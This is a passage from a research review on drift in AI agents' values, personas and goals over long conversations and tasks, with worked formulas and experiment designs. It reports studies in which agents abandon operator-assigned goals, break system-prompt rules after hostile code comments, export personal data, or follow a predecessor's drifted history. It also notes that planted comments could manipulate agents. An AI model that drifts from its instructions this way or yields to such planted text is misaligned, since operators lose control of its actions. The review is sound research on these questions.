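Temkit's main experiment comes closer to measuring the effect of a model's own record. Models judged an item either in a clean context or after 5 to 50 earlier turns with mostly "yes" or mostly "no" verdicts. The earlier verdicts moved the new one towards the majority by about five percentage points on average. Five turns had as much effect as 50. The shift was about twice as large for items on which the model had initially been uncertain.

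This fits Bem's idea that people rely on their past behaviour when their own view is weak. It also fits a plain context effect, in which a run of "no" answers makes another "no" more likely. To tell the two apart, Temkit would have needed a condition in which the same verdicts came from another reviewer.

### Who says it, and on what evidence?

A model that never changed its answers in response to new text would be of little use for research, but it should give good evidence more weight than bad. *Confident but Conflicted* (Qi and Lerman, 2026) tested whether four models do so, using 12 health claims. Each model rated a claim on a 7-point scale, then was given its own rating and reasons next to a contrary claim. The source of the contrary claim ranged from an anonymous Reddit user to the World Health Organization (WHO), and the evidence ranged from a pilot study of 24 people to a replicated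 randomised trial of 8,200.

Qi and Lerman measured the effect by dividing the change in rating by the product of the source's level of authority and the level of evidence, each from 1 to 4. On this measure, the models' ratings hardly changed for clearly false claims, such as that 5G signals break bonds in human DNA. However, the division makes shifts look smallest when the source and evidence are strongest. If a WHO statement based on a large trial (level 4 for both) moves a rating by 2 points, the score is only 2/16, or about 0.13. Before this division, all four models' ratings moved 1 to 2 points towards the false claims when the source was the WHO.

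Even when the studies were weak, attributing a claim to a more prestigious source often produced a larger shift in opinion. This is partly sensible, since the WHO is more likely than a Reddit user to report a study correctly, but none of the statements was real. An agent that accepts attributions in web pages or tool results without checking them could be misled in the same way by anyone who falsely attributes a claim to a prestigious source.

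The models had also written the contrary claims themselves, before the prompt attributed them to an outside authority. They moved towards those claims even with their earlier judgment in view. No condition hid the earlier judgment, so it's impossible to say whether seeing it reduced the shift.

### Debaters who have to commit

The opinions an agent expresses during a debate may not be the ones it settles on. Bandaru, Bindley and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate*, had Republican, Democrat and neutral personas debate topics such as abortion and gun violence for ten rounds. Another model, Mistral 7B, scored each speech from 1 to 7 for agreement with a statement on the topic. In some debates the agents knew that their last speech was a closing statement, and in others it was just another round. The researchers measured how far agents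 returned to their opening positions with the ratio

$$R = \frac{A_{\text{middle}} - A_{\text{final}}}{A_{\text{middle}} - A_{\text{first}}}$$

where the *A*'s are the attitude scores in the opening speech, the middle rounds on average and the last speech. An agent that opens at 6, averages 4 in the middle and ends at 5 has gone halfway back, so *R* is 0.5.

Neutral agents had an average *R* of 0.43 when they gave a closing statement and 0.31 when they didn't. Bandaru and colleagues suggest that agents under pressure to commit return to their earlier views. If so, part of the shift during a debate is temporary. But the difference for Democrats was negligible (0.09 with a closing statement and 0.07 without), and Republicans who gave one instead moved further from their opening position (*R* = −2.18).

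That large negative number may reflect only a small movement. An agent that opens at 5, averages 4.9 and ends at 4.7 has an *R* of −2 after moving 0.3 points. Bandaru and colleagues think the models were returning to a Democratic-leaning position learned in training, which would explain why the Republican agents moved away from their assigned views. Most of the models were small, and all were playing roles, so the result may depend more on how well a model keeps to its role than on how long persuasion lasts.

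### Do agents take on their owners' values?

Outside the laboratory, much of the text in a personal agent's context comes from one person. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 10,659 agents with their owners during the first week of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026. Each agent was linked to its owner's Twitter account. Gemini 2.5 Flash placed the agent's posts and up to ten of the owner's recent tweets on a left-to-right scale of political ideology.

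The rank correlation between the two scores was 0.061, which is statistically significant in such a large sample but very weak. An owner's ranking accounts for only about 0.4% of the variation in the agents' rankings. Correlations for moral values such as care and authority, measured by counting keywords, were between 0.023 and 0.054. The true relationship could be stronger, because a few tweets are a poor measure of someone's politics and many accounts posted mainly about AI or cryptocurrency. Among the 29 pairs in which both sides expressed clear political views, the correlation was 0.676, but that group is too small and unusual to represent the rest.

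Luo and colleagues suggest that agents pick up their owners' characteristics through everyday interaction. As evidence, they report that the correlation between agents' and owners' ideology persisted, at 0.037, among agents without a public profile description. Agents that resembled their owners in one respect, such as emotional tone, also tended to resemble them in others, such as writing style.

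Deliberate instructions could produce the same pattern. Owners can edit private configuration files that the software adds to every prompt, and the researchers couldn't see these files. An instruction to write like its owner could affect an agent's tone, style and politics together. The study also covered only one week of each agent's posts, so it can't show that any agent became more like its owner with use. Showing this would require following the same agents for months, with access to their configuration files.

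## Do character and goals hold over long conversations and tasks?

An agent usually starts a job with an assigned character or goal, such as being a patient tutor or maximising a fund's profit. Most of the text that then fills its context contains no arguments against this assignment, unlike a political book or an opponent's replies in a debate, but some models still stop following it. The instructions may be too far from the latest text, the content of the history may encourage different behaviour, or the model may copy its own earlier actions.

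A prompt assigns an agent a goal for one task, whereas the agent's values come mostly from training and apply across tasks. An agent that drops its goal may therefore be acting on a value that hasn't changed.

### Instructions that fade within eight rounds

In an early test, described in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had two copies of a model talk to each other for eight rounds. Each copy had its own instruction, such as to reply in French or to sound joyful. The researchers then went back to each point in the conversation, replaced the partner's message with a fixed question, such as what to do in London as a tourist, and had the model answer it. A short program scored each answer. For the French instruction, it estimated the probability that the answer was in French.

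In 200 conversations, LLaMA2-chat-70B followed its own instruction less and less and gradually began to follow its partner's. The researchers ruled out the rival instruction as the cause of the decline after a further run in which the partner had no instruction.

Li and colleagues suspected that the model was giving the instruction less weight as the conversation grew, so they tracked this weight, called attention, in one component of the smaller LLaMA2-7B. Attention to the instruction stayed almost level while the model wrote a reply and dropped sharply between replies. If the model weighted all text equally, attention would have fallen with every new word, so the number of words alone doesn't explain the drop. They argue that a model's own words stay close to what its context already contains, while a partner's words add something new.

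They also built a method that boosts attention to the instruction. It kept the model following its instruction and reduced performance less than two alternatives did. But extra attention would probably help a model follow an instruction whatever caused the drift, so this result doesn't confirm the explanation. Conversations between two copies of a model are also a special case. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* discusses the idea that, without a human partner, a model's character settles into whatever mode training reinforced most.

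### A hundred rounds in character

Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, removed the second chatbot and ran much longer conversations. Seven models played eight fictional characters, including HAL 9000 and Michael Scott from *The Office*, for more than 100 rounds. In each conversation, the user either interviewed the character about itself or made ordinary requests taken from real chats, such as a recipe for shortbread. The researchers cut each conversation at ten points, from the empty start to the full length, and added the same test questions at each cut.

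The models kept to their characters less as both kinds of conversation went on, and the decline was faster when the user made ordinary requests. On a personality questionnaire, each model's scores moved away from the character's and towards the model's own scores without a character. The longest conversation had about 110,000 tokens, well within that model's limit, so the instruction to play the character was still in the context when the model stopped following it.

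This return to the default fits the fading-instructions account. Imitation could explain why it happened faster with ordinary requests. A model that has answered 50 questions about life as a vampire has 50 vampire-like answers to copy, but if it has written 50 recipes and travel plans, its earlier answers look much like the default Assistant's. The models eventually lost their characters in the interviews too, so having in-character answers to copy was not enough to prevent the change.

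At the start, models in character went along with more harmful requests than the same models without a character. As the conversations continued and the character faded, they refused more of these requests, until their refusal rate was close to the default. If a company assigned a cautious character to a less cautious model, fading might instead make the model refuse fewer harmful requests.

### Does drift level off?

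If a character fades towards a default, the change should slow down as the model gets close to it. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that drift in conversations does settle at a stable level. At each turn, they compared the probabilities that a test model gave to possible next words with those of GPT-4.1, which had the user's goal and the same conversation. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

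$$D_t = \sum_y q_t(y)\,\log\frac{q_t(y)}{p_t(y)}$$

where *q* is the test model's probability for an output *y* and *p* is GPT-4.1's. It is zero if the two models agree completely and grows as they differ.

In one task, a model had to keep a text to three bullet points in a formal tone while the user asked for more and more personal anecdotes. In another, models played customers who wanted to buy goods or change flights. The divergence stayed within a band in both tasks. To estimate where it settles, the researchers fitted a line to the change from each turn to the next:

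$$D_{t+1} - D_t = a + b\,D_t$$

If *b* is negative, divergence tends to move toward $-a/b$, whether it starts above or below that level. For LLaMA 3.1 8B, this level was 20.4. Reminding the model of the user's goal at turns four and seven lowered it to 17.6.

However, a negative *b* is weak evidence of a force that pulls the model back. Suppose a model never drifts and its divergence varies randomly around 20. A turn at 23 will usually be followed by a lower one because 23 is unusually high, so the expected slope is −1 even without such a force. The rewriting task also lasted only eight turns, too few to rule out a slow rise. Because GPT-4.1 was given the same conversation, any drift that both models shared would not have shown up.

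Dongre and colleagues distinguish this "context drift", in which a model loses track of relevant information, from departure from intended values, which they did not measure. Behavior can also be stable but differ from what was intended. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* found that simulated conversations distorted the intended mix of values in a population even though few of its members changed position.

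### How the Assistant Axis works

*The Assistant Axis* measures character from a model's activations, the numbers that the network computes internally as it reads and writes. The researchers, several of them at Anthropic, first had a model play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost. They used five prompts per role and asked the same 240 questions under each, which gave 1,200 answers per role. They discarded the answers that did not express the role and averaged the activations over the rest. They did the same for answers the model gave as its ordinary self. The axis is the difference

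$$v = \bar h_{\text{Assistant}} - \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R} \bar h_r$$

where each $\bar h$ is an average list of activations and *R* is the number of roles the model fully adopted. To place a new reply on the axis, they multiplied its activations by *v*, number by number, and added up the results.

For example, if a model had only two activations, and they averaged (5, 2) for the Assistant and (1, 4) for the roles, *v* would be the difference, (4, −2). The Assistant average would score 4 × 5 − 2 × 2 = 16, and the role average would score 4 × 1 − 2 × 4 = −4. A reply with activations of (3, 3) would score 6, halfway between them.

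Artificially shifting the activations along the axis changed how the models behaved. When Qwen 3 32B was given the role of an economist and asked where it came from, it normally answered that Alibaba had developed it. After its activations were shifted away from the Assistant, it said it had been born in São Paulo.

### Which conversations move a model along it?

The researchers then simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, 100 on each subject, with a frontier model playing the user. In therapy-like and philosophical conversations, the messages that moved models away from the Assistant were typically emotional disclosures and demands to know what the model was really experiencing. In coding and writing conversations, requests for checklists, technical explanations and edits kept all three models within the Assistant's normal range.

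The user's latest message predicted 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. The researchers conclude that the latest message matters more than where the model was before. If so, an agent that has an odd conversation with a distressed customer should return to normal when someone asks it to fix a spreadsheet. But a user's message in round twelve also reflects the eleven rounds before it, so a clearer test would put the same message after several different histories.

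A reply's distance from the Assistant correlated moderately (0.39 to 0.52) with harmful answers on the next turn, but distance is not the same as bad values. An angel persona and a demon persona were about equally far away, and the demon gave more harmful answers. Still, replies near the Assistant end very rarely led to harm. When the researchers kept the activations from falling below the Assistant's typical level, harmful answers to prompts designed to exploit a persona fell by nearly 60%, with no loss of ability on four standard tests.

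### Coding sessions with the newest models

Fifteen turns of chat about code are a poor substitute for testing an agent that runs tools for hours. The study by Ding and colleagues, in which donated coding sessions weakened models' usual denial that they have preferences, provides better evidence on length. They compared 23 models using a session with 9,643 agent steps. Another model scored the replies from 0 to 3 for how closely they matched the usual Assistant style. Seventeen of the 23 models scored at least 0.3 points lower after real work than after filler text of the same length.

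The gap varied widely among the newest models, tested in September 2026. It was 1.20 points for Claude Opus 5, 0.16 for Fable 5.1 and 0.01 for GPT-6. Some of the differences between models may come from their starting scores. The older Opus 4.1 showed no drift, but it scored only 0.88 after filler, so it had less room to fall than a model that started at 2.5.

These figures depend heavily on the judge. In the largest part of the study, which ran Claude Sonnet 5 on all 57 donated sessions, the gap ranged from 0.17 with the main judge to −0.12 with another of the five judges. The negative figure would mean that real work made Sonnet 5 slightly more Assistant-like. The judges agreed better on which models drifted more than others.

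The shift declined slightly over the sessions, and compaction changed it by an average of only −0.03 points across 169 cases. The few thousand words left after compaction are apparently enough to maintain the working style.

A single reminder returned nearly every model that received it to the top of the scale. However, the reminder described the model as an AI without aesthetic preferences or opinions about the user, which is what the judge rewarded. The recovery is therefore stronger evidence that models follow recent instructions than that their earlier character returned. Even an unrelated exchange in the same format, about converting units, raised Sonnet 5's average from 1.54 to 2.00.

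The coding result is compatible with the finding that models stay near the Assistant while they code. After real work, the models still gave nearly the same answers to "Who are you?" They may have stayed the Assistant but become more casual and opinionated in how they talked, as a colleague might after a long afternoon of debugging.

### A fund manager with two goals

A change in how an agent talks matters little if it still does its job. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested whether agents do by having models manage a simulated investment fund. The system prompt set a goal, either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies in the fund. Each step was one quarter, in which the agent read the news, checked prices and traded shares. The shares fell into two groups, so pursuing one goal meant neglecting the other.

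The researchers measured drift in buying as

$$GD = \phi_{\text{baseline}} - \phi_{\text{test}}$$

where *φ* is the share of the available money that went into stocks suited to the assigned goal. An agent that invests 80% of its money this way when left alone but only 60% under pressure has a score of 0.2. They set negative scores to zero.

News and emails put pressure on the agent to pursue the other goal, but none told it to switch. With a brief instruction to maximise profit, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o both drifted by more than 0.9 over 30 quarters. Drift almost disappeared when the prompt added that profit was the "one and only goal" and that the agent should ignore emissions.

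Much of the drift under the brief instruction may therefore have been a reasonable interpretation of an unclear task. A human manager whose investors repeatedly complained about pollution might also conclude that they wanted more than profit.

Switching goals was harder. The agent had to pursue profit temporarily, then return to its main goal of cutting emissions once the fund reached a certain size. The longer the profit phase lasted, the worse most agents did afterwards. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still bought the right stocks after 64 quarters and more than 90,000 tokens, though it didn't always sell all the wrong ones. All the agents failed to sell the wrong stocks more often than they bought them.

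### Length, noise and borrowed histories

Arike and colleagues ran three further experiments to find the reason. In the first, they replaced the whole profit phase with one message of the same length that repeated a single token. Almost all the drift scores were much lower than after the real profit phase, and they rose only slightly as the message got longer. The distance between the instruction and the decision therefore mattered little.

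For the second, they kept the messages to the agent but replaced all of its actions with random text. Drift rose with the number of these fake turns, and rose more in models that had drifted more before. The researchers take this as a sign that the agents imitate their earlier behaviour, but call the evidence only suggestive because most of the correlations were not significant.

The measure is also flawed, because an agent that copies gibberish can't buy anything and so gets the highest drift score without pursuing profit. This shows that a model may imitate the form of its past replies, but not that it picks up a goal from them.

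In the third experiment, two models continued each other's histories. GPT-4o mini kept to its goal better after a profit phase written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet than after its own. After a profit phase written by GPT-4o mini, Sonnet bought some of the wrong stocks for the first time. Most of these differences were not significant either, and each model still behaved more like itself than like the other.

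### Taking over a job that has gone wrong

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the trading task with newer models. Over 30 quarters of pressure to cut emissions, every model kept to the profit goal almost perfectly except GPT-4o mini, which they had included for comparison. They then gave each of the other models a history in which GPT-4o mini had given in to the pressure, and had it continue for ten more quarters.

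They also reversed a model's goal from profit to emissions by editing the system prompt after 15 quarters of its own trading. Finally, they gave the models a user message that openly contradicted the system prompt.

| | Takes over a drifted history | Has its own goal reversed | User contradicts the system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Recovers | Switches | Follows the system prompt |
| GPT-5-mini | Recovers | Switches | Follows the system prompt |
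| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Adopts the drift | Switches | Follows the user |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning | Recovers partly | Switches | Follows the user |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Adopts some drift | Keeps the old goal | Mostly follows the user |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, reasoning | Recovers partly | Switches | Follows the system prompt more often |
| Qwen3-235B | Adopts the drift | Keeps the old goal | Mostly follows the system prompt |

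Qwen3-235B usually obeyed the system prompt over the user but was among the worst at resisting an inherited history. A model can apparently prioritize instructions correctly and still be misled by a record of another agent's actions. Models that reasoned before acting generally did better, perhaps because they restated the goal each time.

Goal reversal is the closest of these tests to self-perception. The edited prompt makes it look as if the agent had ignored its instructions for 15 quarters, and an observer might well conclude that the agent cared about profit. But the experiment didn't include the same history attributed to another model, so it can't show that Claude and Qwen gave extra weight to their own record.

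Models that inherited a history also inherited a portfolio. Menon and colleagues measured drift from the fund's holdings, so when all the money is invested, the score is the share in the wrong stocks. Suppose a model takes over $900 million of the wrong stocks and puts $20 million a quarter into the right ones. After ten quarters, its score is still 900/1,100, or 0.82, although every purchase was correct. In the goal-switching version of the test, most models bought the right stocks but failed to sell the old ones. This was still a failure, because the prompt told them to use the entire budget, including existing holdings, but it looks more like inertia than a new goal.

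A second simulation, in which the agent sorted a queue of emergency room patients, supports this reading. Most models recovered after taking over from GPT-4o mini, and only Qwen3-235B stayed noticeably off course under pressure. The researchers suggest that most models recovered because the task was simpler and shorter. But the agent also sorted the queue afresh at each step, so it didn't have to undo an accumulation of its predecessor's mistakes.

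### When does length matter?

The trading experiments suggest that distance from the instructions has little effect on its own on whether an agent keeps its goal. But *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) reports that coding agents consistently stopped following rules such as "always run the tests after an edit" in sessions of more than 15 tool calls, and worked better with timely reminders. The paper doesn't compare long work histories with equally long filler, so the cause could be distance or the intervening work.

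*Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) compared how well models follow requirements and prohibitions. Models read a policy file with eight rules about format, then investigated a fictional server fault. Three rules required them to include something, such as an incident number, and five prohibited something, such as bullet points. In the main condition, the context also held descriptions of 20 cloud-computing tools that the models didn't need.

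Mistral Large 3 obeyed the ban on bullet points in 73% of runs at turn five and 33% at turn sixteen, but it included the incident number every time. Two other models showed the same pattern, while Gemma 4 31B broke almost no rules in 363 runs.

Gamage's own control fits poorly with his explanation that the failures come from attention spreading over more and more text. He ran it on two other models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, replacing the tool descriptions with slightly longer ones about neutral monitoring data. Between 62% and 100% of the extra violations depended on the original content, so length could account for at most 38%.

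Imitation could also explain the difference between the two kinds of rule. A model that has put the incident number in fifteen replies has fifteen examples to copy. A reply without bullet points doesn't show that the model was following a rule, and a single slip gives it a bulleted reply to copy. If this is right, prohibitions should hold better when each reply ends with a line confirming that it contains no bullet points. The rules were arbitrary, so a rule that training supports, such as not revealing passwords, may decay more slowly.

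Some failures in long tasks don't involve goals or rules. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) gave nine mostly small or older models chains of simple operations, such as updating account balances. Each time the number of steps doubled, the log odds of success fell by 0.44 with the full history in context and by 0.69 with a shortened one. A likelier cause than long contexts is that each step is a chance to make an error, and an agent seldom recovers from one. If long contexts were the problem, shortening them should have helped. Forgetting to update a balance at step 60 doesn't mean an agent has stopped valuing accuracy, but researchers who count only failures could mistake it for drift.

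The content of an agent's history seems to affect its goals more than the length does. Across these studies, length had little effect whenever researchers filled the context with meaningless or neutral text. The clear declines over long conversations came from meaningful text, which also gave the models other tasks, other people's wishes or new examples to follow. Length alone probably does make weaker models somewhat worse at following arbitrary instructions.

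### Is the agent losing its values or following them?

Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, tested how a coding agent behaves when an assigned goal conflicts with a trained value. The agent worked through 12 requests in a small software project, with a rule in its system prompt that favoured one side of the conflict. For example, the rule might require it to export user records with names attached, because a legal agreement allowed this, or to make all records anonymous. In half the experiments, the code contained comments opposing the rule, ranging from a colleague's casual tip to a notice from the legal department.

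GPT-5 mini never broke the rule to keep names attached when there were no hostile comments, but almost always broke it when there were. The same kind of pressure had almost no effect when the rule was to make records anonymous. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed the same asymmetry. In a payment system where the rule favoured speed over repeated security checks, GPT-5 mini obeyed at first but was breaking the rule in every run by the ninth request. Grok Code Fast 1 instead moved away from privacy, sometimes exporting personal data after comments that praised richer records.

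Violations often increased over the 12 requests, but so did the number of arguments the agent had read. Haiku rarely broke a rule without hostile comments, however many requests it had completed. Even without any pressure, GPT-5 mini and Grok did break the rule to write passwords directly into the code more often over time. A second model that looked for deliberate violations found none among these violations, so they may have been mistakes.

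GPT-5 mini's goal drifted in these experiments, but its values may not have. It followed an instruction that fitted badly with its training until the comments gave it a reason to stop. It might have given the same answer before and after the job if asked whether privacy matters more than convenience. Similarly, the models that dropped their fictional characters returned to their usual behaviour. An operator would see both as an agent that had stopped following instructions, but they are closer to evidence that an agent's values stay stable during work than evidence that they change.

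The same reasoning applies to attempts at manipulation. Arike and colleagues noticed that emails appealing to helpfulness or to avoiding harm influenced their trading agents more than emails bluntly demanding a change. Anyone who can edit a project's comments could exploit this by inventing a security concern to stop an agent from following a legitimate instruction.

Agents don't always abandon a goal that conflicts with their trained values. In the emergency room simulation, the assigned goal was to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, while the pressure, which included patients' deaths, favoured treating the sickest first. The goal conflicts strongly with a harmless assistant's values, yet most of the newer models kept sorting by insurance for 45 steps. They may have treated the simulation as a game, or the instruction may have been too explicit to reinterpret.

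To show that its values had drifted, an agent would instead have to change its answer to a question that its instructions don't settle, in a direction that its training doesn't favour. The trading experiments were a good opportunity to test for this, but neither study reports asking the agents what they thought of climate policy once the job was over. Arike and colleagues did ask the agents at the end what goal they were following, and those that had drifted more were more likely to name the wrong one. That question is about the job, though, and an agent that has bought oil shares for 64 quarters as a fund manager can name profit as the goal and still think that emissions matter.

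## How can a real shift be told apart from role-play?

Suppose Worker C, after six unexplained rejections, agrees that society needs radical restructuring. It may be playing the role of an aggrieved worker, and may stop agreeing when the role-play ends. The words about rejections and rubrics may have made agreement slightly more likely, regardless of who wrote them. Or the history may have changed how the model responds in general, so that it also ranks job applicants or drafts a budget differently while that history is in its context. The survey answer is the same in each case, but an operator has far more reason to worry about a change that affects unrelated requests.

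### Is everything a model writes role-play?

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, argue that a chatbot has no true voice underneath its roles, so that "it is role-play all the way down". They illustrate this with a game of twenty questions in which the model is supposed to think of an object. If the player gives up, the model names an object that fits all its earlier answers. If the player regenerates that reply, the model may name a different object that also fits, so it had never settled on one. They think the model similarly keeps a range of characters in play, and that each new line of the conversation narrows the range.

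Their argument is about base models, which have not yet been trained to be assistants. They accept that the distinction between a model and its characters may start to break down after such training.

When an improvising actor sounds angry, the actor's real intention to seem angry explains the performance. Shevlin (2026) argues in *Three frameworks for AI mentality* that if a model has no intentions at all, something else has to explain why its characters behave so predictably. Patterns in the training text might explain the unstable voices of early models, but Shevlin doubts that they can explain an agent that keeps one persona and one goal while it takes in new information and cooperates with others.

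Experimenters can measure how many other requests a shift affects, and which changes to the experiment it persists through, without settling whether it is real or role-play. Even if every output is a performance, performances differ in how much they cover and how long they last. An actor who plays a miser might still tip generously after the show, or might stop tipping for the whole run of the play.

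| Change to the experiment | If the shift remains | If the shift disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Show the same history as another agent's work | Authorship made no difference | The model gives extra weight to its own turns |
| Use a neutral history of equal length | Length or routine work causes it | The content of the events causes it |
| Label the events as fiction | The words or themes are enough | The model had treated the events as real |
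| Ask for the model's own view, outside the role | The role does not contain it | It was probably role-play |
| Ask about unrelated topics | It belongs to a broad outlook | It belongs to one topic or setting |
| Offer a choice with consequences | It affects what the agent does | It affects only questionnaire answers |
| Remove the history | Notes, memories or training carry it | Nothing outside the context carries it |
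| Resample and reword the question | The answer is stable | It was noise or an effect of wording |

None of these tests is enough alone, because most of the outcomes fit more than one explanation.

### Swapping the author

An authorship swap changes whose work the history appears to be but keeps every word the same. A model doesn't remember writing anything, so "its own" text means the text in its own turns. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) replayed a published conversation with another model as if Gemma 3 had taken part in it. Gemma's internal activations changed in much the same way as in a conversation it had actually taken part in. Experimenters can therefore attribute the same text to the model or to someone else without worrying much about who produced it.

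The dispute over GPT-4o's essays on Putin was hard to settle because the critics didn't compare the size of the shift after the model's own essays with the size of the shift after essays by other people. *Who Flips?* (2026) makes a similar comparison, but it measures changes in answers rather than values. Seven models each received an argument against an answer, either with no author named or with a statement that the model had written the argument in an earlier session. All seven changed their answers more often when told the argument was their own, by an average of 7.1 percentage points.

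That is good evidence that the label matters, but the comparison was with an anonymous argument. An argument from a named colleague might also have been more persuasive than an anonymous one, so part of the 7.1 points could come from naming any author.

An authorship effect is evidence against a plain context effect but not against role-play, because a model playing Worker C would also tend to stay consistent with Worker C's earlier lines.

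### A worked example

An experimenter needs four conditions to measure how much of a shift depends on authorship, because the authorship label could change the answers even when nothing bad happens in the history. The figures in this invented example are the percentages of runs in which a model agrees that workers need stronger unions.

| | Neutral history | Rejection history | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
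| Model shown as the author | 32 | 50 | 18 |
| Another agent shown as the author | 30 | 42 | 12 |

The method is called difference-in-differences:

$$(50 - 32) - (42 - 30) = 18 - 12 = 6$$

Reading about the rejections moves the answer by 12 points when they happened to somebody else, and being the worker in the story adds 6 more. An experimenter who looked only at the top row would attribute all 18 points to the model's own experience. Noticing only that both rows rise might lead an experimenter to conclude that authorship is irrelevant.

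The catch is the number of runs. The standard error of the result is

$$\sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{4} \frac{p_k(1-p_k)}{n}}$$

where the *p*'s are the four proportions and *n* is the number of runs in each condition. With 100 runs per condition, it is 9.6 points, so an effect of 6 points would be invisible. It takes about 1,000 runs per condition to bring the standard error down to 3 points, and even then the effect is only two standard errors from zero. More runs don't remove the effects of wording, so the experimenter should repeat the whole design with several versions of the question and the history.

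The two starting points should also be close together, as they are here, because equal changes in percentage points can be very different changes in log odds.

The same calculation works for the other tests. An experimenter can replace the authorship label with one that marks the events as fictional, or compare answers to questions about work with answers to unrelated questions.

### Neutral histories and fictional ones

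The neutral history in the example has to contain work, not filler text. Ding and colleagues found that somebody else's sessions had about as much effect as the real coding sessions. If they had compared the real sessions only with filler text, the events of a particular job would have seemed to matter. A good neutral history matches the original in number of turns, tone and how much the model wrote, and leaves out only the mistreatment.

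Labelling the events as fiction tests more directly whether the model treats them as its own situation. Lampinen and colleagues found that a science-fiction story in the context changed the model's activations much less than a conversation did. They take this as consistent with the idea that a conversation cues the model to adopt a role, whereas a story is only about someone else.

But a story also has a different format from a conversation, with no lines in the model's own turns. A cleaner test would keep the transcript unchanged and add one sentence at the top, such as "The following exchange is from a training exercise." If the shift persists, the words and themes of the transcript are probably enough to cause it. If it disappears, the model may have stopped playing a part, or it may have sensibly given less weight to events that never happened, as a person would after learning that a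 news report was a hoax.

### Asking the character, then the model

The most obvious test is to ask what Worker C thinks of the system and then ask what the model thinks. This only works if the second question takes the model out of the role, and changing the pronoun doesn't do that.

Yuan, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates*, show how much the framing matters. They gave 12 models a set of answers to a moral questionnaire that either endorsed or rejected a value, such as respect for authority. The models then took the Political Compass questionnaire, whose economic and social axes each run from −10 to 10. One version presented the moral answers as the model's own. Another attributed them to an unnamed person whose politics the model had to predict. In a further version, the model played a strategist choosing the positions most likely to win that person's vote.

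For utilitarianism, the average distance between the endorsing and rejecting versions was 3.7 points when the model answered for itself, 5.4 when it answered for another person and 6.1 when it answered for the strategist. The models' answers shifted more for another person than for themselves on six of the seven values, though the difference on fairness was negligible. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the models' own values partly influence their first-person answers. If so, the difference between the first-person and other-person shifts roughly measures how strongly training limits a model's shift during role-play. The first-person version is still role-play, though, because the prompt tells the model what its morals are.

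These figures also show how much a prompt can do without any work history. When the prompt presented moral answers as the model's own, answers endorsing authority put the models 6.8 points closer to the authoritarian end of the social axis than answers rejecting it, a difference of about a third of the axis's length. Worker C's loss of faith in the system was far smaller. The two studies used different questionnaires, and Yuan and colleagues compared two opposite prompts, while Imas and colleagues compared bad treatment with good. Still, a few lines describing an outlook can clearly have a large effect, so the small size of a shift is no reason to think it must be deeper than role-play.

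Models may also exaggerate a role. Yuan and colleagues gave the same questions to 100 people. Those who mostly endorsed utilitarian choices were 0.8 points further to the economic right than those who mostly rejected them, while the models moved 2.4 points. On the social axis, the difference was about the same for people and models. An experimenter could tell a fresh copy of a model to play an aggrieved worker and compare its answers, item by item, with those of a copy that has really had its work sent back. If both copies shift most on the same items, and exaggerate in the same way, role-play is the more likely explanation.

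To get the model's own view, the experimenter has to tell it that the job is over and that it should answer as itself. This instruction can also change the answers, as reminders did in Ding and colleagues' study. The experimenter therefore has to give the same instruction to a model with a neutral history, so that comparing the two models' answers shows how much of the shift remains, apart from the instruction's effect.

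### Resampling, rewording and changing the audience

Shanahan and colleagues propose a behavioural way to sort false statements that also works for opinions. If a model is making something up, regenerating its reply many times will produce many different answers. If it is playing an honest character who is mistaken, the answers will be much the same each time. A deceptive character's answers may also be stable, but they should change with the listener. In their example, a crooked car dealer faces two buyers, one who knows only the car's age and one who knows only its mileage. The dealer has to lie to each buyer about the fact that buyer doesn't know, so an experimenter who plays both buyers can catch the lie.

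The equivalent test for Worker C is to ask it the same question while posing as its manager, a colleague and a stranger from outside the company. If it calls the system unfair only when a colleague asks, it is adapting to its audience. An opinion that stays the same across askers and wordings is at least a stable feature of the model's answers in that context.

Stability doesn't rule out role-play, however, because a model can play a consistent character consistently.

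### Removing the history

When a demoted foreman returned to his old opinions in the 1950s, the change was informative because he could have kept his new ones. An agent has to return to its earlier answers once its whole history is removed, so removing it only checks that the experiment is set up correctly. If some of the shift remains, a memory file, a leftover summary or an unannounced model update is probably responsible.

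Persistence therefore has to mean something narrower for an agent than for a person. The useful test is whether a shift lasts through a new role, a new subject and some intervening work while the old history is still in the context. The result can depend on how the shift is measured. In Jhaveri and colleagues' experiment, Gemma's frustration faded from its replies but not from its questionnaire scores.

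### Choices with consequences

One might expect role-play to stop when something is at stake. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) used choices with something at stake, along with several other methods, to argue that a bias in models was more than role-play.

Some models can't identify themselves when researchers access them through an API without a system prompt. Under these conditions, GPT-4o showed no preference between "GPT" and "Gemini" when matching each name with pleasant or unpleasant words. It favoured GPT on 94% of the items when the prompt identified it as ChatGPT, but on only 0.2% when the prompt identified it as Gemini. The models even came to prefer an invented model, Kingo, and its invented company after researchers told them in a prompt that they were Kingo.

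Lehr and colleagues tried to exclude other explanations in several ways:

- **Negated identity.** "You are not ChatGPT" contains the same name but did not make the model favour GPT, so merely mentioning a name isn't enough.
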